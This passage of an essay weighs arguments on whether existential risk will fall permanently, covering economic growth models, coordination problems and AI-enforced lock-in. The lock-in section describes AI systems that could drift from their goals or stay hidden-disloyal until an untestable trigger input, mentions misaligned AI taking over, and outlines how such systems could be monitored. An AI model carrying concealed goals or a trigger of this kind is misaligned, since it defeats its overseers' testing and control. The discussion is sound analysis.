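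Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* gives a political reason to expect relapses. Each generation can control its own risk but has little power to monitor or punish the generations that follow. Most of the loss from extinction would fall on people not yet born, and the living are often impatient and only somewhat altruistic. Every generation is therefore tempted to spend less on safety than would be best for all generations together. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, at least a hundred thousand others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

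That calculation overstates how much past carelessness matters to later generations. If they are alive, they have already survived the earlier risk and have nothing to make up for. Self-interest also discourages large relapses. At 20% risk per century, someone who lives for 80 years has about a 16% chance of dying in an existential catastrophe that causes extinction, so they have a strong reason to want the risk reduced. At 0.01% per century, the chance is less than one in 10,000, and a selfish person has little reason to pay for more safety. Thorstad's argument therefore best supports the view that risk will stop falling once it is low enough to satisfy the people alive at the time.

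### Models with more than one dangerous period

*How bad would human extinction be?* (Muñoz Morán 2023), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends Thorstad's model by using years instead of centuries and allowing risk to vary in any way over time. The time of perils becomes one case of a broader "Great Filters Hypothesis", in which humanity passes through one or more periods of unusually high extinction risk, with low risk in between. In one example, a dangerous century is followed by 500 safer years, another dangerous century, and then 10,100 safer years.

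The full technical report, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, combines four paths for risk with five paths for the value of each year. It also varies persistence, or how long a safety measure keeps working. In the table below, the measure removes one ten-thousandth of the extinction risk while it works, and every year has the same value. The report gives results in years of life in the world of 2023, converted here to days.

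| Path of extinction risk | Measure works for 5 years | For 50 years | For 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.18 days | 1.7 days | 16 days |
| One dangerous period, then low risk | 3.2 days | 32 days | 114 days |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days | 26 days | 140 days |
| Exponential decline | 0.19 days | 1.8 days | 18 days |

These values are small because the measure is tiny and every year is assumed to have the same value. If value instead grew with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space, the five-year measure in the second row would be worth about six million times as much.

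Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value of a short-lived measure only slightly. Muñoz Morán puts the loss at about 25%, although the report's own figures imply 18 or 19%. We should expect a loss of about that size if the second period is a single century at about 20% risk, since four out of five worlds would survive it. In the relapse example, dangerous periods last five centuries each and recur forever. Only 11% of worlds would survive even ten separate centuries at 20% risk. An endless series of relapses would therefore be ruinous for the time of perils hypothesis, though a single future relapse is only a modest problem for it.

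If the measure works for 2,000 years, the order reverses and the world with two dangerous periods gains more, because the measure is still working when the second period arrives. But Muñoz Morán hypothesizes that large reductions in risk will not often last more than 50 years, because political and technological change will weaken them. Somebody else might also have taken a similar measure later anyway, which reduces the difference that the first one makes. Even if the 50-year limit is right, risk could stay low for much longer if people replaced each measure before it failed.

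In all 20 scenarios, the expected value of reducing risk is finite, even if the universe lasts forever. This result is limited because Muñoz Morán's proof assumes that the yearly risk approaches some level above zero, which makes humanity certain to die out eventually. The proof does not cover a risk that falls exponentially to zero, one way humanity could achieve existential security in the strict sense.

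### How likely is a permanent fall?

Some of Thorstad's critics reply that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable to matter. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argues that even a 1% chance of an enormous future makes the expected stakes enormous. Thorstad's own table illustrates this. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, but gives a 1% chance to a two-century peril followed by a risk of 0.01%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1.7v, compared with 0.1v if constant risk were certain. If the later risk is instead one in a million, the cut is worth about 160v.

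Chappell is right that a model that is probably correct can't determine the expected value by itself. But this argument is about what people should do, not what will happen. Someone could accept it, devote a career to reducing existential risk, and still think there was a 99% chance that the risk would never stay low.

Thorstad also denies that the hypothesis deserves a probability of 1% by default. People can invent any number of detailed claims about the far future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Chappell answered that this is nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. An important difference is that most people want humanity to survive and some are working to lower the risk, whereas nobody is trying to bring about a time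 of carols.

Toby Crisford, a commenter on Chappell's essay, first objected that taking the hypothesis seriously requires absurd confidence about the distant future, because giving humanity a real chance of lasting millions of centuries means putting the risk in almost every one of them extremely close to zero. Crisford then withdrew the objection. If the risk in century N is about 1/N, the chance of lasting N centuries also falls roughly as 1/N, and the expected length of the future is infinite. Ord found the same decline for an observer who is unsure how high a constant risk is, so believing in it does not take wild confidence. But it leaves no chance of surviving forever, so Crisford's correction answers the objection to Chappell's argument about expected value without showing that humanity could achieve existential security.

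*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), also from Rethink Priorities, examines the version of the hypothesis in which AI ends the danger. It breaks the case for giving existential risk reduction overwhelming priority into 18 premises, and suggests that the case may rest on a probability below 1%. Bernard does not defend a probability for any single premise and accepts that some may be unnecessary. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all 18 were true would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be about 2%. But the premises include claims about how high the risk is now, whether the future will be good, and which moral theory is correct. Someone could reject several of these and still expect AI to keep the risk low, so the 1% figure is not an estimate of the chance of existential security.

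Two readers of Thorstad's forum post discussed how likely the time of perils hypothesis is before considering specific mechanisms. The first argued that if risk is high now, it has risen either permanently or temporarily, since humanity would probably not be here if it had always been this high. Neither possibility seemed much stranger than the other, so this reader would not put the hypothesis below 10% without a strong argument. The second replied that Thorstad was doubting a narrower claim, that a short period of peril would be followed by very low risk. Risk might instead keep rising, swing up and down, or drift at random, and many reasonable ways of weighing these possibilities would favour continued danger. The first reader admitted overlooking the swings and conceded that such reasoning might put the probability of the hypothesis between 0.1% and 10%.

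The first reader also compared humanity with a person whose risk of death suddenly jumps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. This happens to people who catch a dangerous infection or are shot at. If they survive, their risk usually soon falls again, but it rarely falls far below where it started, which the reader counted as a point against a permanently safe future. Even if humanity's risk returned to the natural level, as Ord estimates it, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting a billion years.

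The second reader doubted that the comparison with a recovering patient applies at all. A patient recovers because the body returns to its normal state, but humanity will not return to a time when nobody knew how to build nuclear weapons. Since technology drives the danger, the reader thought it a mistake to estimate how risk will change without looking closely at technology.

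## The view that rich societies will buy lasting safety

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that people might achieve lasting safety just by becoming richer, without the greater wisdom that Sagan and Ord hope for. Another thousand pounds buys food and shelter for a poor family but makes little difference to a rich one, while the rich family has at least as much to lose by dying. As incomes rise, people should therefore give up a growing share of their possible consumption for safety.

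In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a first draft posted on the EA Forum, Aschenbrenner found that existential risk could rise and later fall as an economy grew. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality followed it. Some think pollution does too, because countries pollute their air while they industrialise and clean it once their citizens can afford to. A Kuznets curve for existential risk would explain the time of perils, because people are now rich enough to build weapons that could destroy humanity but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

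Evidence on ordinary dangers gives this view some support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that as incomes rise, societies seem to invest more in safety and become less likely to go to war. The environmental evidence is weaker. Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that economists widely concede that growing wealth will come too late to prevent serious environmental harm, though it may prevent the most extreme warming.

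### The model

Aschenbrenner's original model divides workers and scientists between two sectors, one making consumer goods and the other making safety. The hazard rate rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of safety. The economist Charles Jones had modelled a similar choice in 2016, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the result in both models a "pivot to safety".

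In their 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a simpler model. Technology, A, is the most that people could consume if they ignored safety, and it grows at a steady rate g. They actually consume a fraction x of it, so consumption is Ax. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous kinds of production. The hazard rate is:

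hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it. If α is 1, doubling technology while keeping x fixed doubles the hazard. If β is 2, halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. The model requires β to be greater than α, so people can always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

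A planner chooses x at every moment to maximise expected welfare. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that the planner's policy makes cumulative risk finite, and so leaves a chance of surviving forever, if and only if γ is greater than 1. This result holds at any ordinary discount rate, so it applies even if the planner is impatient.

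The planner cuts consumption until the welfare lost from a further 1% cut equals the welfare gained from the added safety. That gain is proportional to the hazard rate multiplied by the value of the whole future. When γ is above 1, the value of the future levels off while the welfare loss from a 1% cut keeps shrinking as people grow richer, so the hazard must also keep shrinking for the loss and gain to stay equal. When γ is below 1, the loss and the value of the future grow at the same pace, so the hazard settles at a constant level. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls as 1/t, which is slightly too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever.

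Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. In their calibration, a year of life today is worth about four times what a person consumes in a year. If consumption quadrupled, a year of life would be worth about ten times the new amount. The same threshold matters in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, which weighs faster growth from AI against the risk of extinction. When the equivalent of γ is above 1, the planner in their model accepts very little risk, however much AI would speed up growth.

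The hazard rises at first because the planner sacrifices nothing for safety while society is poor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world that starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and reaches a hazard of about 0.1% per year in 2024. The hazard keeps rising for roughly another 25 years before the planner begins to cut consumption. In this simulation, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe from 2024 on is about 65%.

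### A worked example

Suppose α is 1, β is 2, technology grows by 2% a year and γ is 1.5. In the long run, the planner lowers x in proportion to A^−0.6, or by 1.2% a year. Consumption then grows by 2 − 1.2 = 0.8% a year. Technology growth raises the hazard by 2% a year and the fall in x lowers it by 2 × 1.2 = 2.4%, so the hazard falls by 0.4% a year. If the hazard starts at 0.1% per year, cumulative risk is 0.001/0.004 = 0.25, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.25), or about 78%.

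Now suppose that people lower x only in proportion to A^−0.5, as a planner with γ below 1 eventually would. Consumption grows by 1% a year instead of 0.8%. The two effects on the hazard cancel, so it stays at 0.1% per year and the chance of surviving forever is zero. The table compares the two societies, assuming both start by consuming everything they can.

| Years from the start | Share consumed, safer society | Consumption, safer society | Hazard per year, safer society | Survival so far, safer society | Consumption, other society | Survival so far, other society |
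|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.1% | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 30% | 2.2 | 0.067% | 92% | 2.7 | 90% |
| 500 | 0.25% | 55 | 0.014% | 81% | 148 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.0006% | about 3,000 | 0.002% | 78% | about 22,000 | 37% |

After a century, the safer society would be about a fifth poorer than the other, and its chance of having survived would be only two percentage points higher. People living then could not easily tell from experience which policy would eventually fail.

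The safer society must also limit its consumption so much that after 500 years its people consume only a four-hundredth of what they could, though that is still 55 times what their ancestors consumed. Even then, the risk would take about 1,700 years to fall to 0.01% per century, the lowest level in Thorstad's table, whereas the time of perils hypothesis predicts such a fall within a few centuries.

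The fall in risk also depends on growth continuing. A thousand years of 2% growth multiplies technology by nearly 500 million. If growth then stopped, the hazard would stay at about 0.002% per year, and the society could expect to last roughly another 55,000 years. Growth that continued could still be too slow: if technology grew only as a power of time, that power would have to be greater than 5 in this example for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever.

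Faster growth improves the odds of permanent survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. They calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise those odds by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years. If people expected faster growth in future, they would also have more to protect, so the planner might start spending on safety earlier.

### Whether money can buy the safety

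Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis, but objects that the original model makes consumption the source of danger. This fits climate change, since people burn fuel in order to consume, but it fits engineered pathogens and misaligned AI much less well, because those dangers come mainly from advances in technology. Aschenbrenner could not simply replace consumption with technology, since technology is an input to both sectors of his model, including the one that produces safety.

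A reader called Alex HT gave one defence in the comments on Aschenbrenner's forum post, arguing that ideas do no harm until people act on them. Understanding synthetic biology is not dangerous in itself, but many laboratories producing exotic organisms might be. Alex HT accepted that AI could be different, because once people know how to build a dangerous system, a single copy might do as much damage as a hundred.

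Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. It meets the formal objection, because technology now raises the hazard directly and the planner still brings it down. But much of the argument now depends on the assumption that β is greater than α. If α were 2 and β were 1.5, a society that held consumption steady and put every gain into safety would still see its hazard rise by 1% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell towards zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilisation. They assume β is greater than α to study the cases in which survival is possible, so the model can't show that safety will always be affordable. Aschenbrenner had given a similar warning about his original model, in which catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous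 and the returns to research diminish quickly.

Thorstad's other technical objection is that safety technologies, such as asteroid deflection, can themselves be dangerous. In the newer model, spending on safety has diminishing returns but never increases the hazard. This assumption is realistic for air filters but less realistic for some AI safety research, which can also make AI systems more capable. Such side effects would not necessarily defeat the argument, since a planner could buy filters first and avoid the most dangerous research. But they would make safety more expensive, and if they grew along with technology, they could make it unaffordable.

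### Whether rivals would buy it

Carl Shulman has made a more basic objection, which another reader quoted under Aschenbrenner's forum post. The model assumes that a single planner sets policy for the whole world, and Shulman thinks this is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". If we applied the same method to other risks, we would predict that the world would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs in war, that there would be no nuclear arsenals, and that governments would have prepared for a new coronavirus after the SARS outbreak.

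One problem is that safety is a global public good. A country that pays to reduce extinction risk protects everyone but bears the whole cost, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the politician and economist Andrew Leigh adds that future people cannot vote or pay for their own protection. A government that prevents a catastrophe also gets little credit, because nothing visible happens.

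Spending on existential risk appears to fall far short of what would be justified. Leigh cites a 2025 estimate by Jones that spending more than 8% of national income to reduce AI risk could be justified even if people cared nothing for future generations. In 2020, Ord put worldwide spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million a year, or roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. But they also cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at a conventional rate.

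Free-riding alone would delay the Kuznets curve but not eliminate it. Suppose the world in the worked example consisted of twenty equal countries, each responsible for a twentieth of the danger. A country that restrained itself would bear all of the lost consumption but receive only a twentieth of the benefit. All twenty would therefore wait to cut consumption until technology was about seven times more advanced, roughly a century later. By then the hazard would be about 0.7% per year. It would eventually fall at the same rate as in the original example, but the chance of permanent survival would drop from 78% to roughly 10%.

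Rivalry could be worse than free-riding. Shulman points out that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that they may do so however rich they are. For such a country, restraint risks defeat, which doesn't become easier to bear as consumption rises. Greater wealth may even make a race more attractive. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence. The companies can expect to gain from achieving it when the market is below a certain size, but in a larger market they race even though achieving it has negative expected value.

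Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result assumes good policy, and that bad policy could weaken or reverse the link between growth and safety. They reply that slowing technology would lower cumulative risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of becoming richer. Shulman's examples suggest that such failures are common, though it is harder to know whether they would last for centuries. He also thinks that agreement between rivals matters much more than wealth, and that if people solved the coordination problem and understood the risks well, they could have both very low risk and high consumption.

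### Whether danger makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner argue that the danger discourages people from preventing it. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), they compare the risk of one person's death with the risk of human extinction. Both risks give a selfish person a reason to enjoy things now. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but they can't make up for extinction this way, because it would leave no descendants.

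Suppose 1.25% of people die each year, births replace them, and the annual risk of extinction is 0.1%. If people have no other reason for impatience, a selfish person discounts the future at about 1.35% a year, but a family that values all its generations equally discounts it at 0.1%. If extinction risk doubles, the selfish person's rate rises only to about 1.45%, while the family's rate doubles and the future becomes worth half as much to it. The people who care most about future generations therefore lose the most motivation. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to invest in avoiding it.

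This would make the Kuznets curve harder to achieve, but less so than it seems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner already weight each future year by the chance of surviving to that year, and the hazard in their model still falls. Their planner also discounts the future by 2% a year for other reasons, so doubling an annual hazard of 0.1% lowers the value of the future by only about 5%.

The effect also depends on the kind of protection people can buy. A measure that removes a fixed amount of risk, such as 0.01 percentage points per year, is worth less when long-term survival is less likely. But a detection system that stops one pandemic in ten prevents more deaths when pandemics are more likely. For Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner, doubling the hazard from 0.1% to 0.2% would make such a system nearly twice as valuable. The paradox is therefore strongest for patient people who can only reduce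 risk by a fixed amount, and it may not arise at all for measures that reduce risk by a fixed proportion.

### When new inventions cause the danger

The argument so far treats the hazard as a state risk. If it is a transition risk instead, faster growth no longer has the same advantage, because people who carry out the same hundred dangerous experiments in fifty years instead of a hundred still have to survive all of them. To cover such cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of technological progress raised to the power ζ.

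Without any safety policy, the speed of growth does not affect cumulative transition risk if ζ is 1. Faster growth lowers that risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. ζ would be above 1 if experiments were more dangerous when many took place at once. With an optimal planner and steady growth, the Kuznets curve can still appear, but β must now exceed α + ζ. If α is 0, ζ is 1 and β is 2, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, as in the worked example.

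The planner also makes faster growth safer in a wider range of cases. With γ at 1.5 and β at 2, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk whenever ζ is below 5, provided the planner is already making sacrifices for safety. This result relies on safeguards that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens is one example, since it costs the same whether ten laboratories are at work or twenty, but some safeguards, such as protective equipment, have to be bought for every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model exaggerates the advantage for this reason, and they do not treat it as a thorough study of transition risk.

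Their December 2025 version combines the two kinds of risk. According to its abstract, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, says this rate can be finite, because very fast growth may increase transition risk by more than it reduces state risk. This implies that growth can be too fast, although the newsletter concludes that people can escape risk by accelerating growth.

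In a 2020 comment on Aschenbrenner's draft, Trammell agreed that the model left out "experiments that might go wrong". How much this omission matters depends on whether the risk comes from existing technologies or new ones. Trammell guessed that most of the current risk comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. He supposed for illustration that the risk was 1% per century, and that stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8%. But he also noted that most of the risk Ord expects this century comes from technologies not yet developed. The argument for faster growth is therefore weakest for the dangers Ord considers largest.

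AI could also advance too quickly for growing wealth to help much. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. If the economy grew 2% a year, people would become 3% richer in that time, and the hazard in the worked example would fall by less than 1%. Even with 30% annual growth, the hazard would fall by about 9%.

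In the growth models, safety spending increases as people become richer. Gan finds that an AI company should instead put the most computing power into safety research, relative to what it gives customers, early in an 18-month period, because early discoveries protect every later system. Gan's scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to early safety research lowers this to 51%, while giving up the equivalent of about two months of customer services.

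Delay can help more if the company uses it for safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), a slowdown by itself adds state risk without reducing transition risk. But a company could first spend all its computing power on safety research and then develop AI along its original path, starting later. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of services. These figures depend on assumptions about how much a month of research improves safety, which nobody has measured. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for faster growth in technology as a whole, so their case does not conflict with delaying more dangerous work while safety research continues.

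## The view that AI-run institutions could keep a safety rule in force for millions of years

In the growth models, one planner sets safety policy for the whole world and never changes its aims. Real governments' aims do change, because leaders die, voters change their minds and armies switch sides. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes of change. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think people could use it to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

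One of their examples is a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Suppose that in 2060, after a narrow escape from an engineered pandemic, most of the world's powers agree that nobody may ever again build a weapon that could end civilisation. They would be attempting lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is far less open than before. Nobody in 2050 could have said whether such weapons would exist in the year one million, but if the ban worked as intended, a well-informed observer in 2070 could be nearly sure that they would not.

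### Storing and copying the rule

People in 2060 couldn't list every weapon their descendants might invent, so cases would soon arise that the drafters of a written rule had not foreseen. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose authors wrote too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the rule in a mind instead. The founders could copy a human brain into software, if that becomes possible, or train an AGI by discussing with it at length how the rule should apply to difficult cases. If engineers in the year 9000 wanted to build a machine for steering asteroids, they could ask this mind whether the machine counted as a weapon.

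The mind would have to survive unchanged until then. Computers store data as discrete symbols, so they can compare several copies and correct any that differ from the majority. The same method works for decisions. Suppose that five copies of a judge each err 1% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least three err at once, and the chance of that is:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

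With an error rate of about one wrong decision in 100,000, judges who made one ruling a year would still make about ten wrong rulings in a million years. A few more copies would almost eliminate these errors.

| Copies voting | Wrong majority | Expected wrong rulings in a million years, at one ruling a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | about 300 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 |
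| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 0.3 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 0.01 |

Each extra pair of copies makes a wrong majority nearly 30 times less likely, so the number of copies needed to keep the total number of errors constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. An institution that made a thousand times as many decisions would need about nine copies instead of five.

Storage would also be affordable. Finnveden and colleagues link to a rough calculation based on the error rate of ordinary computer memory, which gives a single bit a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. If a computer keeps five copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value every day, a petabyte of data (a thousand terabytes) has a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. Doing this at five sites, in case of fires and earthquakes, would take 25 petabytes. Somebody would have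 to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware throughout.

All these figures assume that the copies fail independently. That is reasonable when a stray particle flips one bit, but much less reasonable when the copies hear a persuasive argument, because identical minds are likely to make the same mistake. If all the copies make the same mistake in one case in a thousand, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many copies vote.

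### Keeping the institution loyal

A perfect record of the ban would be useless if the people enforcing it stopped caring. Human officials always want other things too, such as status or their own survival. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore have AI systems that share the institution's aim do the essential jobs, from inspecting laboratories to commanding soldiers. Designers could test these systems in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read their thoughts directly.

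Nobody yet knows how to make sure that an advanced AI system has the goals its designers intend, which is known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think that the founders would face a relatively easy version of it. They would need only roughly human-level AI. If they could also keep unaligned systems out of use, they could afford slow and expensive methods, such as studying how each part of a system works. The systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly, either. An enforcer that judged borderline cases a little differently would be good enough if it stopped every flagrant violation and rarely interfered with ordinary life. (If developers fail to solve the problem before they deploy AGI widely, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world.)

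A system that starts out loyal might later undergo value drift, an unintended change in its goals. Error correction can't prevent this, because it protects only against accidental damage to data. An AI inspector that had studied virology for three hundred years might process everything it learned without error and still end up with different goals.

The institution could guard against drift by consulting fresh copies of the original judge. When the engineers asked about their asteroid machine, the institution would start up several copies that had learned nothing since 2060, brief each one on the evidence in a different order, and let them debate and vote. If their verdicts depended on the order, something irrelevant would be influencing them. Fresh copies could also question more experienced systems and raise the alarm if those systems' reasoning seemed to break the original rule. Systems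 that did routine work could return to a tested state every day.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that testing could miss a disloyal system, which might behave well until it received a signal that its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. They suggest supervising any system that meets an input unlike those in its tests, and examining its internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

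If the judges still couldn't agree, the institution could choose an option that was imperfect but not catastrophic. For a weapons ban, this would usually mean refusing permission. An institution that greatly feared drift could go further and stop all philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress. But refusing to allow the asteroid machine would leave people exposed to asteroids, and a civilisation that stopped inventing things too early could not leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

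### Preventing rivals from breaking the ban

The last step is to stop anyone from overthrowing the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume it is dominant, meaning that no rival can contest its military and economic power. Its AI systems would not need crops, so they could survive years of darkness after an asteroid strike on nuclear power or stored energy. Human workers couldn't bring it down by going on strike, because AI systems would do all the essential work. Only somebody who attacked it could do serious harm.

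In the extreme case, the institution could assign each person an AI system to watch them all the time. Finnveden and colleagues think the computing power that rented for about $10 an hour in 2022 probably equals or exceeds a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. But they note that the price of computation has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. After a hundredfold fall, the cost would be about $7 trillion a year, which a world made much richer by AGI could afford.

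They doubt that stability would require so much surveillance. The institution would have to stop people from leaving for space without permission and control weapons that could threaten it. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, if some arguments could corrupt its AI systems. They are most uncertain about computer security, because a single hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world.

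### How confident Finnveden and colleagues are

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption are solid. They are less certain about aligning the AI systems and keeping them aligned, although they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they admit they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

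They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so without growth or new technology. Over trillions of years, it would have to travel through space, and it might meet a more powerful alien civilisation. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years, and that the probability should be at least 20%. Even then, usable energy would eventually run out, and some unknown physical event might end everything sooner. Aliens are the most likely of these threats to disrupt a lock-in, but probably not for billions of years.

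All these judgments concern what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about whether anyone will attempt it. Someone who thought a million-year ban 80% likely to be feasible, but only 10% likely to be attempted if feasible, should put the chance of such a ban at 8% at most. The argument also starts from an agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers. Shulman, who co-wrote the argument, criticised Aschenbrenner's model for assuming such coordination. An argument about feasibility can reasonably assume this, but it leaves out the difficulty of reaching agreement, which Finnveden and colleagues themselves consider a much larger obstacle than cost.

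### AI-enforced treaties

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that rival countries could build AI systems to enforce treaties between them, including a weapons ban, without a dominant institution. The United States and China, for example, could keep their own governments and armies but agree that all their military and police AI systems would comply with the ban. If a president ordered a banned weapon, those systems would not build it. Both countries could benefit by avoiding an arms race or a war.

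This could stop a government from promising to disarm and later changing its mind, a problem that has weakened many arms treaties. But each country would have to verify the goals of every relevant AI system in the other. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers become much better at understanding how AI systems work inside. It would be harder than checking that the other side had sawn up its bombers, because a spy plane can't photograph an AI system's goals or find a copy on a hidden server. A treaty between two countries also wouldn't bind a third, so it would have to include every country able to build the weapons, and its members would have to police small groups within their borders.

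Weaker countries might have another reason to refuse. In a note in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essay series, MacAskill points out that nuclear weapons help defenders, because even a much stronger aggressor does not want to suffer a nuclear attack. A country that gave them up would want other protection against invasion. The treaty might then have to cover conventional war as well, making it much broader than a ban on a few weapons.

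### Lock-in escape velocity

The founders of a weapons ban would not need all the technology from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can initially secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to find a way to stay in power for another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their remaining lives faster than they aged. The founders of a ban could do the same, starting with ordinary inspections and adding more reliable AI enforcers as they learned to build them.

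For the ban to be permanent, its chance of failing must fall from one period to the next, even if each period is twice as long as the last. If that chance stayed at 10%, the hazard rate would roughly halve with each period and so fall as 1/t, which MacAskill notes is just too slow for permanence. In the last column below, the chance of failure also halves each period.

| Time since the ban began | Chance it has never failed, with a 10% risk in every period | Chance if the risk halves each period |
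|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 90% |
| 310 years | 59% | 82% |
| about 10,000 years | 35% | 81% |
| about 1.3 million years | 17% | 81% |
| about 1.3 billion years | 6% | 81% |
| For ever | 0 | 81% |

Even the less successful ban would have about a one-in-six chance of lasting a million years, far better than its chance under any constant risk of failure high enough for people to plausibly notice in the first decade. Its failure would not necessarily be fatal, because a civilisation can often survive a short relapse, such as one in which the ban collapses and people restore it five years later.

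People could extend periods of caution in the same way. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI could pause frontier development for one month, then extend the pause if its leaders found they needed more time. A month is much easier to agree on than several decades. But modest commitments can also grow in ways nobody intended, and MacAskill warns that a few minimal norms could gradually lock in a whole social order.

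### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. That would be the average fall if, for example, this century had a one-in-three chance of settling everything important about the future and otherwise settled nothing. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, such as AI-run institutions, concentrated power and the settlement of space. The estimate is a personal judgment about how much will be settled, and the outcome could be a dictatorship as easily as a weapons ban.

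The estimate depends partly on when AGI arrives. MacAskill cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in 2025 put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Ord's July 2026 forecast for AI able to take over the world had a median date of 2038 and a similarly wide range, which extended beyond a century. Even if AGI arrives early, a permanent ban may not be possible at once, because developing AI that is stable enough could take more time, according to Finnveden and colleagues.

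### Hanson's and Karnofsky's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an immortal institution would keep its values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can already outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age biologically, but he writes that it "consistently rots".

Hanson thinks software rots because complex systems become fragile as they adapt. As programmers add features for new customers and machines, once-separate parts of the program come to depend on one another. Each change then makes the next one harder, until it is cheaper to replace the program. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson finds similar patterns in legal systems and empires, and suggests that global institutions might decay too. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees about software. In a reply that Hanson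 quotes in *Why Does Software Rot?*, Lemire offers the open-source programs that run the internet as a counterexample.

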